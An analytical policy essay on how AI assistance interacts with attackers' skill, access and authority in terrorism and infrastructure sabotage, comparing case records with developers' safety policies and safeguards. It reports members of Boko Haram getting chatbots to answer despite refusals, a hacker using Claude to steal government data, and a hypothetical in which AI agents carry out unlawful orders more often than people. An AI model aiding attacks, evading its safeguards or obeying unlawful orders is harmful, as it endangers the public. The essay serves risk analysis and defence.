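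Plotters have mostly asked chatbots for the kind of help that earlier plotters got from internet forums or from each other in messaging apps. Small Wars Journal (2025) describes a separate database of plots and attacks from 2025, in which people used AI to learn, to make pictures of the attack they had in mind, and to improve their plans in conversation.

Some plotters who used AI carried out attacks. On January 1, 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army Green Beret, caused an explosion in Las Vegas after using ChatGPT in his planning. Counter Extremism Project's *Artificial Intelligence and Extremism* calls this the first known criminal use of ChatGPT "of such magnitude" in the United States. Livelsberger shot himself just before the explosion, and seven other people had minor injuries. The FBI thought it was most likely a suicide, so the case may not count as terrorism.

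In May 2025 a 25-year-old man carried out a bombing in Palm Springs, California, that killed him and injured four other people. According to US prosecutors, he had consulted an AI chat program, and an associate had supplied him with materials, so part of his access came from a person rather than from the AI.

The deadliest of these cases, a car bombing in Delhi that killed at least a dozen people in November 2025, was outside the area ICCT studied. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports that a cell aligned with al-Qaeda had used ChatGPT for research before the attack. Indian investigators made a similar allegation in May 2026, according to CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*. But the question CSIS quotes from their charge sheet was about a rocket, not a car bomb. The cell clearly used AI, but that doesn't establish that AI contributed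 to the explosion.

In all these cases, nobody knows what the attackers would have done without a chatbot. Chatbots are now so common that police would expect to find them on many suspects' phones, just as they would a search engine. Stronger evidence would be a case in which a plotter was stuck, got hard-to-find information from a model, and then carried on. Livelsberger's case does not fit that description, because he had years of military training and OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him information that was already public.

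Plots with a known AI connection also seem to be a minority. Cook (2026), in *EU warns of a chilling new terror menace 25 years after 9/11*, reports that ten EU countries recorded 45 terrorist attacks in 2025, including failed and foiled attempts. Six people died, and none of the attacks caused mass casualties. Even if all eleven of ICCT's plots had taken place in the EU that year, they would be less than a quarter of that total. The comparison is rough because ICCT covers a longer period and a larger area, and police do not always say whether a suspect used AI.

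Many attacks need so little planning that AI can add almost nothing. Cook describes a 16-year-old boy in Finland who stabbed three fellow students in 2025. He needed no expert knowledge or special access.

European security services also describe a threat that is "persistent rather than fundamentally transformed", according to *In Their Eyes* (Lecerf, Vlagyimirova and colleagues, 2026), which examined 41 official reports from 23 EU countries. Most of those reports came out in 2025, so they are weak evidence about the effect of current models.

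Chatbots answer some questions that they should refuse. Tech Against Terrorism, an online watchdog, sent more than 2,300 requests based on real terrorist cases to 27 models, and the German broadcaster DW reports that 32% of the requests produced "genuinely usable" information. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) reports that the US Government Accountability Office got viable attack plans from four popular chatbots in a test published in November 2026. Such tests measure what a model will write, not what a user can carry out. The biologists in Anthropic's virus-planning trial wrote much better plans with AI, but none of the plans would have worked as written.

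### Boko Haram

The best evidence on an organised group comes from Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge researcher who has spent almost a decade studying Boko Haram, a jihadist movement in north-eastern Nigeria. In summer 2025 and early 2026 she interviewed former members about their use of AI. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, her study draws on 57 interviews with 27 people.

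They told her that both of the movement's main factions had set up specialist AI units behind the front line. Foreign jihadists, some of them linked to Islamic State, had come to Boko Haram's camps between 2023 and 2025 to train selected commanders. The trainers provided laptops and kept helping after they left. About 30 to 50 leaders and chosen fighters attended one session. The models sometimes refused requests, but trained members could often get an answer anyway.

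Rank determined who could use AI. Ordinary fighters generally could not, so they passed their questions up to a commander or the AI unit and waited for an answer. Commanders' authority over the fighters let them control access to AI and order fighters to act on its advice.

Former members said AI had made their explosives more powerful and their attacks better coordinated. One recalled that the group had once sent 200 fighters into an operation and lost 60. He said AI helped them learn that it sometimes made sense to send only 20, though they might have learned this from the losses alone.

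Juelich does not measure how much AI improved the group's performance, or claim that AI enabled attacks the group could not have carried out before. Former members may also misremember or exaggerate. But members of two rival factions would be unlikely to invent the same specialist units. Graig Klein, a terrorism specialist at Leiden University, also said the interviews supported what his own work had begun to uncover, according to France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026).

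AI sometimes helped the group do something foolish. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* describes one faction that used AI to copy a motorcycle stunt from a film. Eighteen fighters died in training, and eight managed the stunt.

Boko Haram can lose people to bad advice and try again, while someone working alone may get only one attempt. The group already had weapons, territory and fighters who would follow orders, so a useful answer from a model could affect many attacks. The same answer might help little if a lone plotter has no materials and has never done anything similar. Of the three factors, AI increased only Boko Haram's capability, but the group was in a much better position than a lone plotter to use it.

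An AI unit may also protect a group against losing its experts. *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, an analysis by Broekaert and Clarke for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, reports that Islamic State's vehicle bombs had become worse by the end of the battle for Mosul in 2017, mainly because so many of its skilled engineers had died. The group still had leaders and followers, but it was losing tacit knowledge. A model could have replaced some of what the engineers knew, but not their practice at building things.

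Published propaganda is a poor guide to how well terrorist groups understand AI. Broekaert and Clarke found that Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan and Pakistan gave its supporters amateurish advice about AI in a June 2025 magazine. The magazine called AI a personal religious duty, then retracted that as a mistake. An analyst who had read only the magazine might have concluded that jihadists barely understood the technology, although trainers had by then been visiting camps in Nigeria for about two years.

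AI skills seem to spread between armed groups by the same routes as knowledge of weapons and tactics. This makes smaller wars relevant to catastrophic terrorism, since they give such groups weapons and experienced fighters. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) concludes that more such wars would probably increase the expected harm. It also concludes, with only moderate confidence, that AI-assisted planning is likely to raise two of three factors: how often terrorists attempt a catastrophic attack, how often they succeed and how severe the results are.

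Some of Juelich's interviewees said they were open to mass-casualty weapons, and some said the group had considered them in the past. The group's use of AI has remained conventional. Its fighters and territory would not give it the laboratory skill that such weapons require, which Aum Shinrikyo struggled to develop even with far more scientists.

### Gradual change or a neglected threat?

CSIS expects AI's effect on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Terrorist groups are usually cautious about new technology because a failed experiment can expose them to the police or kill their own members. Guns and several types of bombs accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade, and groups keep using them because they work. CSIS predicts that AI will make less skilled attackers modestly more competent, but doubts that it can replace the trust, money and experience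 behind a complex operation or stop an untrained person from panicking.

Broekaert and Clarke similarly think AI makes the worst scenarios more severe but the more likely ones only moderately worse. They add that small gains in efficiency can compound over time, as in the chain model, where the chances of passing each step multiply. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* treats entirely new methods of attack as theoretical and predicts that AI will make some existing activities more efficient.

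Groups also tend to use new technology badly at first. Broekaert and Clarke describe clumsy experiments, followed by refinement and then a sharp rise in effective use that lasts until the authorities find a response. If Boko Haram was still experimenting when Juelich's interviewees left, its later use could be more dangerous than the use they described.

An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) expresses concern that AI companies are neglecting this gradual change. It argues that companies should take conventional attacks as seriously as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) ones, and hire terrorism experts. It warns that a major attack planned with AI could turn the public further against the technology and provoke heavy-handed regulation.

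This differs from CSIS's view less than it seems to. CSIS expects AI to matter most for things like propaganda and recruitment, and thinks terrorists who attack will mostly keep to guns, bombs and other proven methods. If that is right, a company that tests its models only for help with CBRN weapons is preparing for the attack that terrorists are least likely to attempt. It does so because such an attack could kill far more people.

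Terrorism has recently killed roughly 7,000 people a year worldwide. If AI made conventional attacks 10% deadlier, it would add about 700 deaths a year. If AI also raised the annual chance of a biological attack that killed a million people by 0.1 percentage points, it would add 1,000 expected deaths a year. A small change in either guess would reverse which effect is larger. But the 700 deaths would come every year, while the biological attack would most likely not happen for centuries.

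Conventional attacks can also be catastrophic by the lower thresholds. In March 2024 gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall near Moscow, enough to pass the casualty threshold in California's SB 53. But the law's definition of catastrophic risk would probably not cover such an attack even if the gunmen had planned it with a chatbot, because help with planning a shooting is not one of the kinds of AI involvement the definition requires. The complaint that companies neglect conventional attacks therefore applies to the law too.

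### The Belfer Center's pre-mortem

In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has gone wrong and work backwards to what might have caused it. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in October 2026, considers how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments might contribute to a chemical, biological or cyber attack. The paper, written by Juelich, the computer scientist Stephen Casper and two others, ends with nine predictions that later events could prove wrong.

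Casper explained their reasoning to the Harvard Gazette in Pazzanese's (2026) interview, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* The paper defines a "major" event using SB 53's thresholds for casualties and damage. Casper predicts that a very large attack with AI will probably involve either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards.

The prediction is plausible, since an attacker has an obvious reason to choose a model that will not refuse. It is also fairly hard to disprove, because it rules out only well-protected closed models. If a terrorist did get help from one of those, people might decide afterwards that its safeguards had been poor. Former Boko Haram members said they had got past the safeguards on several leading chatbots. Some people would count this as proof that the safeguards were poor, and others as proof that a trained group can beat good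 ones. The prediction can be properly tested only if people agree in advance on what a good safeguard is.

It also concerns access to a model, so it doesn't specify what kind of person the attacker will be. A laboratory employee and a stranger could both download an open-weight model, but only the employee would have a place to use its advice.

### Sabotage by insiders

The classic case of insider sabotage took place in Maroochy Shire in Queensland, Australia, where Vitek Boden had worked for a contractor that installed computerised controls for the sewage system. He left the company in December 1999 and applied for a job with the local council, which turned him down. Between February and April 2000 he interfered with the system dozens of times, using equipment and knowledge from his old job.

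About 800,000 litres of raw sewage ran into parks, rivers and the grounds of a hotel, killing marine life and turning a creek black. Engineers at first blamed the trouble on ordinary faults in a new system, which gave Boden weeks to continue. Police eventually stopped his car and found the equipment, and in 2001 a court sentenced him to two years in prison.

Boden knew his trade, but nothing about the case suggests unusual brilliance. He succeeded because he had access to the Maroochy system, along with local knowledge from his work. A much better engineer who had never seen the system would have had to learn how it was set up and then find a way to reach it. Boden had no authority over anyone at the council and did not need any. When he carried out the attacks, he still had access even though his contract had ended and he had no job at the council.

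An even less capable saboteur had the same advantage in Kansas. In March 2019, about two months after leaving his job at a rural water district, Wyatt Travnichek logged in remotely and shut down part of its water treatment. He told investigators he had been too drunk that night to remember anything, and later pleaded guilty.

Neither man needed AI, and it is hard to see what it would have added. AI might matter more to an employee who has access to a system but doesn't understand it, such as someone in the accounts department of a water company, because it would give them the kind of knowledge that Boden already had.

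Neither case came close to causing mass casualties. Boden had access to pumps and sewage, and greater intelligence would not have given him anything more dangerous to release. An insider can be very likely to succeed and still be able to do only limited harm, so insider status alone is a poor measure of danger.

### Recent attacks on water and energy

Outsiders have also gained access to utilities. In April 2025 hackers took control of a small dam in Bremanger, in western Norway, and released about 500 litres of water a second for roughly four hours. Nobody was hurt, and the river could carry far more water. Norway's security service blamed pro-Russian hackers. By most accounts the dam's digital security was weak, so the hackers probably did not need great skill. They are not known to have used AI.

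In a more ambitious attack on Poland on December 29, 2025, hackers struck more than 30 wind and solar farms and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. The farms lost contact with the grid operator but kept producing electricity, and the heating plant kept running. Polish officials blamed Russia, though analysts disagreed about which Russian service was responsible.

The hackers also attacked a manufacturing company on the same day. CERT Polska, Poland's national cyberattack response team, suspected that the hackers had used a language model to write part of a destructive program for that attack. Hackers able to break into dozens of energy sites could presumably have written the program themselves, so AI probably saved them some time.

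The Polish attackers were much more skilled than the arsonists who damaged Berlin's electricity network five days later, but achieved much less. The Berlin fire cut off about 45,000 homes in freezing weather, some for more than four days. Left-wing extremists claimed responsibility. The arsonists did not need a job at the power company or access to its computers, and investigators have not reported any use of AI. Capability and insider access are poor predictors of harm when anyone who wants to damage a system can reach part of it.

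Cases in which AI clearly did a lot of the work are harder to find. In February 2026 Gambit Security, an Israeli company, reported that a hacker had used Claude to help steal a large amount of data from Mexican government bodies, and it listed Monterrey's water utility among the victims. This was theft, like the AI-run espionage that Anthropic disclosed in 2025. A hacker who can read a utility's files may still be unable to operate its pumps, and no water supply is known to have failed.

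Broad definitions can make AI sabotage look more common than it is. The RAND Forecasting Initiative has asked forecasters about AI-enabled attacks by states on infrastructure. It counts an attack if credible reporting calls it "AI-assisted", and AI-written phishing emails can be enough. This rule is practical for settling a forecast, but it would put an attack in which AI wrote one misleading email in the same category as one that AI planned and carried out.

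By far the worst recent damage to an energy system has come from people with authority over an army, and no hacker or disgruntled employee has done anything comparable. Russian missiles and drones have repeatedly left millions of Ukrainians without electricity, and the World Bank and its partners estimated the damage to Ukraine's energy sector at around $20 billion by the end of 2024. These attacks are war rather than terrorism or sabotage, and the commanders had weapons as well as the power to order their use.

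### The cases side by side

| Case | Skill held | Access held | Authority held | What AI added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boko Haram, to 2025 | Combat experience | Weapons, territory, AI accounts | Commanders over fighters | Advice; members reported gains that nobody measured | More conventional attacks |
| Las Vegas, 2025 | Military training | No special access | None used | Help with planning, value unknown | Attacker dead, seven people slightly hurt |
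| Palm Springs, 2025 | No known expert training | Materials from an associate | None | Answers to questions, value unknown | Attacker dead, four people hurt |
| Delhi, 2025 | Educated cell, including doctors | Its own materials | Unclear | Answers to questions, link to the bomb unproven | At least a dozen dead |
| Maroochy, 2000 | Knew the system | Equipment from an old job | None | No AI | Large sewage spill |
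| Kansas, 2019 | Knew the plant | Login from an old job | None | No AI | Part of a treatment process shut down |
| Norway, 2025 | Probably modest | Broke in remotely | None known | None known | Water released, no injuries |
| Poland, 2025 | Expert | Broke in remotely | Probably state backing | Perhaps some code | No loss of power or heat |
| Berlin, 2026 | Probably modest | No inside access | None known | None known | About 45,000 homes without power |
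| Monterrey, 2025–26 | Unclear | Broke in remotely | None known | Help with breaking in | Data stolen |

These ten cases are not a representative sample, and AI played a known or suspected part in only six. None of the six is known to have led to a catastrophe, even by California's threshold. Boko Haram's fighters have killed more than 50 people in a single attack, including in the village of Mafa in September 2024, but there is no public evidence that AI contributed to that massacre, and the group was carrying out massacres long before it used chatbots.

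The absence of a catastrophe among ICCT's twelve plots is weak evidence that the risk is low. If each plot had an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that none did would be 0.99^12, or about 89%. Even if each had a 22% chance, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no catastrophe. A 1% chance per plot would be alarming if hundreds of people were making such plots, but twelve cases are too few to distinguish it from zero.

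Plots that fail are also over-represented in what researchers know about terrorists' use of AI. After an arrest, police can search a suspect's phone, and prosecutors can describe any AI chats found on it in court. Suppose 80 clumsy plotters and 20 competent ones all use AI, and police catch three-quarters of the clumsy ones and a quarter of the competent ones. Court records would then cover 60 clumsy plotters and five competent ones. The share of competent plotters would appear to be about 8% instead of 20%, and AI would look less useful than it was.

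Despite this bias, everyone would notice an attack that killed hundreds of people. They could still miss AI's part in it, especially if the attacker ran an open-weight model on a private computer and left no records with a company. Quiet intrusions into utilities are easier to miss altogether, so the missing sabotage cases may include successful ones.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) warns against inferring future risks only from past experience, which it calls the Lucretius problem. It proposes that analysts first systematically imagine unprecedented catastrophes, then try to assign probabilities to them. But a vivid scenario can seem more likely than it is. Past cases include the mistakes and bad luck that imagined scenarios tend to leave out, as when eighteen fighters died copying a film.

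## How threat models and safeguards use the three factors

An AI developer that tests a model for dangerous abilities has to consider who might use them. Most large developers publish part of this thinking in a frontier safety policy, a set of rules linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve of these policies, whose shared components include capability thresholds, security for model weights and limits on deployment. A capability threshold usually depends on who the model would help. For example, if a policy requires stronger safeguards once a model can help a novice make a known weapon, a model that helps only experts may not trigger them.

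### Whom developers have in mind

Zhang, whose Tsinghua project also described the grades of model access, collected the descriptions of threat actors for CBRN weapons and cyberattacks in twelve policies as they stood on April 21, 2026. Eight policies describe attackers by skill, training or resources. Amazon's describes "a non-subject matter expert" seeking a weapon. Magic, a company that builds AI for programming, gives the most detailed description: a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million to spend on computing. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia don't describe attackers, and xAI gives at most a label such as "terrorists".

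None of the descriptions presents the attacker as an employee of a laboratory or a power plant. Google DeepMind's "well-resourced state actors" come closest to having authority, but the phrase refers to a state's resources, not to who gives the orders. Zhang also points out that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have largely published no such descriptions, although they cannot withdraw a model after releasing it.

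The parts of the policies that Zhang's survey does not cover differ somewhat. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still describes weapon makers by their training and money. Its lower threshold concerns people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree. Its higher threshold concerns a team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. A model crosses the higher threshold if it replaces a world-class specialist the team would otherwise have to recruit.

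The same policy covers authority under a different heading, AI that can automate or greatly accelerate research. Anthropic recommends that developers of such AI make a strong case that "malicious employees and other insiders with maximal levels of access" would get no significant help in causing a catastrophe. It expects this to require controls on staff "up to and including the company's CEO". Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock-market listing on November 10, 2026 that it had met the threshold for this recommendation because of the progress it expects from future models.

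The recommendation is for the whole industry, however, and Anthropic does not promise to follow it if other companies do not. Anthropic itself plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for problems, including suspicious behaviour by insiders. This is still more than it once planned. In May 2025, the company excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that its security standard for more dangerous models had to withstand, according to the change log in Anthropic (2026).

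OpenAI's main document is its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which refers to novices, experts and terrorists. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with Californian and European law, and its thresholds also concern novices, experts and small organisations. It mentions insiders only in the chapter on security, which says that OpenAI screens and monitors its staff and protects unreleased weights with controls such as multi-party approval. These measures address OpenAI employees who might steal a model and do not apply to, for example, a water company employee who misuses one.

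OpenAI considers access when it sets priorities. The framework concentrates on biological and chemical weapons, partly because a nuclear weapon requires fissile material and specialised equipment that few people can get. That is a good reason not to worry much about the general public, but a weaker reason to ignore the few people who already work with such material. A test on novices would not show how much a model helps those people.

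Both companies also compare a new model with a baseline from a fixed date in the past. OpenAI's baseline for novices is the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's baseline for novel weapons is a world with only the best AI of 2023. Small improvements add up against a fixed baseline and eventually cross the threshold, whereas NIST's moving baseline can make every release look harmless. However, a fixed baseline exaggerates what the latest model adds.

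In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The user's skill matters much less with such a model, so distinguishing novices from experts in a threat model is much less useful, and it becomes more important to ask what the user can connect the model to.

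Google DeepMind and Meta both described attackers by skill and resources in the versions Zhang surveyed, from September 2025 and April 2026. Meta went further on access, writing that its assessments consider an attacker's "access to compute, restricted materials, or lab facilities", so they could in principle distinguish a laboratory employee from an equally trained stranger. Google DeepMind argued that the people who would gain most from a model's help with CBRN weapons are unlikely to be able to steal its weights, an ability it measures on a scale from RAND.

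### Where insiders fit on RAND's and Zhang's scales

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* sorts people who might steal a model into five tiers of capacity. As Zhang summarises them, they are:

1. amateurs
2. professionals taking an opportunity, such as one security expert with a few weeks and up to $10,000
3. cybercrime syndicates and insiders
4. leading hacking institutions, such as those of major states, on a standard operation
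5. the very best of those institutions on a top-priority operation

An insider ranks alongside a crime syndicate, presumably because a job at the company makes up for having less money and fewer helpers. This weakens Google's argument, which compares poorly resourced attackers with the third tier. Most people with little money could not match a crime syndicate, but one who worked at Google might pose as great a threat without the syndicate's resources.

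RAND's scale ranks attackers by their ability to steal AI models, so it doesn't measure how dangerous insiders are in other settings. For example, a chemical plant technician might rank as an amateur on it and still be the most dangerous person at the plant.

Zhang's own system describes any misuser by six attributes. The right-hand column below gives the closest of the three factors.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | Closest factor |
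|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Types requests into a chatbot | Extends what AI can do | Capability |
| Prior domain knowledge | Knows nothing relevant | Has mastered the field | Capability |
| Organisational capacity | One person or a tiny cluster | An institution that preserves its knowledge | Capability |
| Operational infrastructure | Uses what the public can use | Runs large permanent facilities | Access |
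| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | Access, through buying |
| Time horizon | Under a day | Over six months | None directly |

Six scales are useful because an attacker can rank high on some and low on others. Zhang's example is a radicalised researcher with graduate training in microbiology who works alone, can use a university laboratory and has less than $1,000. A model would teach this person little biology but might help with planning. Zhang therefore suggests testing the model on planning tasks, with PhD-level participants instead of undergraduates.

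Differences in funding show why a single ranking of attackers is misleading. Zhang cites a study of forty jihadist plots in western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than about $50,000 in today's money. Aum Shinrikyo's sarin programme cost about $69 million. A policy that covers only "well-resourced" attackers would therefore leave out the people behind almost all of the European plots, some of whom may have had jobs that were useful for an attack.

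Insiders fall in the second of four infrastructure tiers, "privileged", because they use restricted resources that someone else controls. People who own their facilities rank higher. This order makes sense as a ranking of independence, since an employer can revoke an insider's access, but not always as a ranking of danger. For example, a worker in a uranium store ranks below a gang that has a private laboratory but no uranium.

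Authority has no row. Organisational capacity measures the group, so a general and a private in the same army get the same score. Zhang designed the system so that others could add attributes, and an attribute for how many people or machines follow a person's orders would distinguish the general from the private.

### One model, three people

CSIS recommends that an evaluation name the harmful outcome, the actor, what that actor already has and which obstacle the model removes. Suppose a developer follows this advice for a plant that stores a dangerous substance. The developer considers three people with the same model and the same bad intentions: a novice with no connection to the plant, a trained employee, and a senior official in the ministry that runs it.

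| | Novice | Trained insider | Senior official |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already has | Internet access | Training, a pass and local knowledge | Staff who follow orders |
| Main obstacle | Skill and access | Gaps in knowledge, fear of getting caught | Somebody may refuse |
| Test | Can beginners complete a harmless practical task? | Can trained staff solve problems that used to defeat them? | Does an unlawful order in an exercise get carried out? |
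| Comparison group | Beginners with only the internet | Similar staff with their usual tools and colleagues | The same exercise with human staff instead of AI agents |
| "Safe" means | Few more beginners succeed | The model does not make harmless employees dangerous | Agents stop unlawful orders at least as often as people do |

In a hypothetical set of tests, a model raises novices' success rate from 2% to 3% and insiders' from 30% to 60%. In the official's exercise, human staff carry out 10% of unlawful orders and AI agents carry out 60%. A developer that tested only novices would find an increase of one percentage point and might reasonably call the model safe, missing the much larger differences in the other two tests.

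The novice trial would also be the hardest to run well. To have an 80% chance of detecting that one-point increase, the developer would need about 3,800 people in each group, compared with about 40 for the insiders' increase. However, insiders are harder to recruit, and an employer may not want a study of how dangerous its staff could become.

The developer's control over the result also decreases from left to right in the table. The developer can do a lot to stop novices by training the model to refuse. An insider's questions look like ordinary work, so the outcome depends partly on how well the plant supervises its staff. In the official's case, the ministry decides whether agents replace people and whose orders the agents accept. A model that refused every question about weapons could still fail in this case if each order looked routine.

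### Refusals and missing training data

Developers try to limit capability mainly by making models refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic combines this with classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, and exempts some trusted users whose work requires discussing dangerous subjects. The exemption is sensible, but it places the fewest restrictions on people with relevant jobs, so the check on who qualifies has to be good. Refusals offer little protection in open-weight models, because users can train the models to stop refusing.

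A developer can instead leave dangerous material out of a model's training data. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data before releasing the weights. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor.

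The removal raised the share of the test that the model failed from 9.5% to 19%, but it cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over the earlier model. Hacking relies heavily on general programming skill, which a company selling a coding model can hardly remove. The method may work better where the dangerous knowledge is more specialised. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered material about biology out of small models' training data and found that the models still lacked the knowledge even after a lot of retraining on such material. The models could still use the information when somebody supplied it, though, and an insider may be able to supply it from documents at work.

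American law mostly leaves these choices to developers. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety policy and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, but it has no rules on what a model must refuse or what its training must leave out. New York's RAISE Act will also require published policies from January 1, 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks.

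### Screening orders, customers and staff

Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with known dangerous ones and check who the customer is. This screening protects the step where a digital design becomes physical material, so it can work even if an attacker has excellent AI, provided that suppliers do it.

US health officials issued a voluntary screening framework in 2023. CSIS reports that an updated version was due in August 2025 and was still unfinished a year later. CSIS wants the framework to cover both public and private laboratories. Even complete coverage would not affect a laboratory employee who already handles the dangerous material and so does not need to order it.

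Identity checks on AI users are also mostly voluntary. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud computing companies verify their foreign customers' identities, which could reveal who was running a large open-weight model. It had not adopted the rule when the Biden administration left office a year later. An insider would usually pass such a check, because it verifies a person's identity but not their intentions.

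The law is stricter about some materials. After the 2001 anthrax letters, Congress required people who work with listed pathogens and toxins to pass an FBI background check. Security at chemical plants has been weaker since July 2023, when Congress let the main federal programme for high-risk sites expire. That programme checked workers against the government's terrorist watchlist. Like other vetting, both checks miss people with no known warning signs.

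### Checks on people in charge

A two-person rule requires a second person to approve or take part in a dangerous action. The US military uses one for handling nuclear weapons, though not for the president's decision to launch them. AI companies have borrowed the idea for model weights. Anthropic said in October 2024 that it planned to require multi-party authorisation for access to weights, and OpenAI lists multi-party approval among its controls.

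No American law requires an AI company to have such a rule, though SB 53 does require large developers' policies to cover how they protect unreleased weights from "internal or external parties", which includes insiders. The protection also depends on who the second person is. If both approvers owe their jobs to the chief executive, they may be unwilling to refuse the chief executive's request.

A company can divide power more broadly by letting an outside body check its leaders. Since April 2026, the trust that elects most of Anthropic's board has been able to request external reviews of the company's risk reports, and it must approve the reviewers. Anthropic made this rule itself and can change it.

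The US Defense Department has a comparable rule for machines. CSIS notes that the department requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. This is the department's own policy, so the officials it restrains can rewrite it. CSIS wants independent tests of whether human judgment remains meaningful when AI chooses the options and shortens the time to decide.

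Whistleblowers can expose a leader whom nobody inside can stop. SB 53 protects employees who report a catastrophic danger, but only if their job involves assessing or managing safety incidents. An engineer outside that group who noticed a secret change to a model would have to rely on other laws or company policy. In March 2026 Anthropic published a policy against retaliation that also lets employees ask informally whether something breaks the company's safety rules.

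Independent audits are slowly becoming a legal requirement. Illinois passed the first state law to demand annual audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Some companies have begun voluntarily. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes a pilot in which four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, work on site and can talk to employees. They will evaluate the alignment of OpenAI's models, its safeguards and its monitoring. An auditor could find no problems in these three areas without learning who has the power to switch off the safeguards or monitoring.

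OpenAI's internal safeguards focus on how models behave. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists protection against misuse under external release, and alignment tests and close monitoring under internal use. Constantin reports that the company began monitoring its most capable training runs continuously after the Hugging Face incident. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes and adds about 20% to computing costs. It might also catch an employee misusing a model, but a senior employee may be able to decide what happens to the alert.

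These checks apply to people inside a company or a government department, and would not stop a national government that wanted to misuse a model and could change the rules.

### Where the next effort should go

Anderljung and Hazell divide misuse into three stages, in which a person gains a dangerous ability, uses it to do harm, and then faces the consequences. Acting at the first stage can prevent many kinds of harm at once, but it also blocks many legitimate uses, so they prefer measures at the later stages where those are good enough. They think restricting a model makes most sense when the possible harm is severe, later measures would not work well alone, and the restriction can target dangerous uses without affecting many others.

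Help with weapons of mass destruction clearly meets the first condition. People who would rather guard materials and positions mostly dispute the second. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, want governments to improve later measures instead of restricting models. But a government that has left its DNA-screening framework unfinished for a year may be slow to improve the others, and a developer has to decide about its next model now.

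As a compromise, CSIS advises governments to preserve the barriers that still matter and to aim safeguards at whichever barrier AI is weakening. These two aims can conflict, because a barrier that AI has badly weakened may no longer be worth defending. For biology, CSIS favours physical barriers and recommends screening customers and DNA sequences. For cyberattacks, there is often no physical barrier to strengthen, so CSIS suggests limiting access to the most capable models while giving defenders secure access.

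Much of the dispute is about how many harms a safeguard covers and how long it lasts. Suppose restricting a new model halves the risk from every kind of misuse for four months, until an open-weight model catches up. That prevents a sixth of a year's total misuse risk. Suppose also that better guarding of one material halves the risk from that material for ten years. If the material accounts for 5% of all misuse risk, guarding it prevents a quarter of a year's total risk, more than restricting the model does. If it accounts for 2%, guarding it prevents only a tenth, which is less. These figures are invented and leave out cost, but they show how two careful people could disagree about which safeguard to prefer.

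Developers have their own interests in this dispute. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urges governments to require developers, companies that host models, businesses that deploy them and users to "secure the systems they control". Spreading the duty is reasonable, since OpenAI cannot fix a hospital's network, but it also means OpenAI would not bear the cost alone. The 272 specialists surveyed in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) put more of the responsibility on developers and governments.

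The same experts gave some support to those who worry about authority. They estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would cause a catastrophe within five years, defined as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Even with practical safeguards, they put the chance above 10% both for weapons and cyberattacks and for the centralisation of power. These figures are averages of personal judgements, and a severe cyberattack could reach the financial threshold without killing anyone. The experts also did not compare particular safeguards. Still, they did not treat concentrated power as a minor risk compared with weapons, whereas most safety policies focus on threat actors who have little power.

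Positions inside AI companies may be the best place for extra effort, because guarding them combines the advantages of both approaches. With only a few leading developers, controls would be needed at far fewer sites than controls on chemicals or laboratory supplies. A rule that two independent people must approve any removal of a model's safeguards would apply to every kind of harm the model could assist. It would hinder both a thief with a stolen login and a chief executive, and it would remain useful after a competitor caught up. The rule would do nothing about open-weight models, and a government with power over both approvers could still have the safeguards removed.
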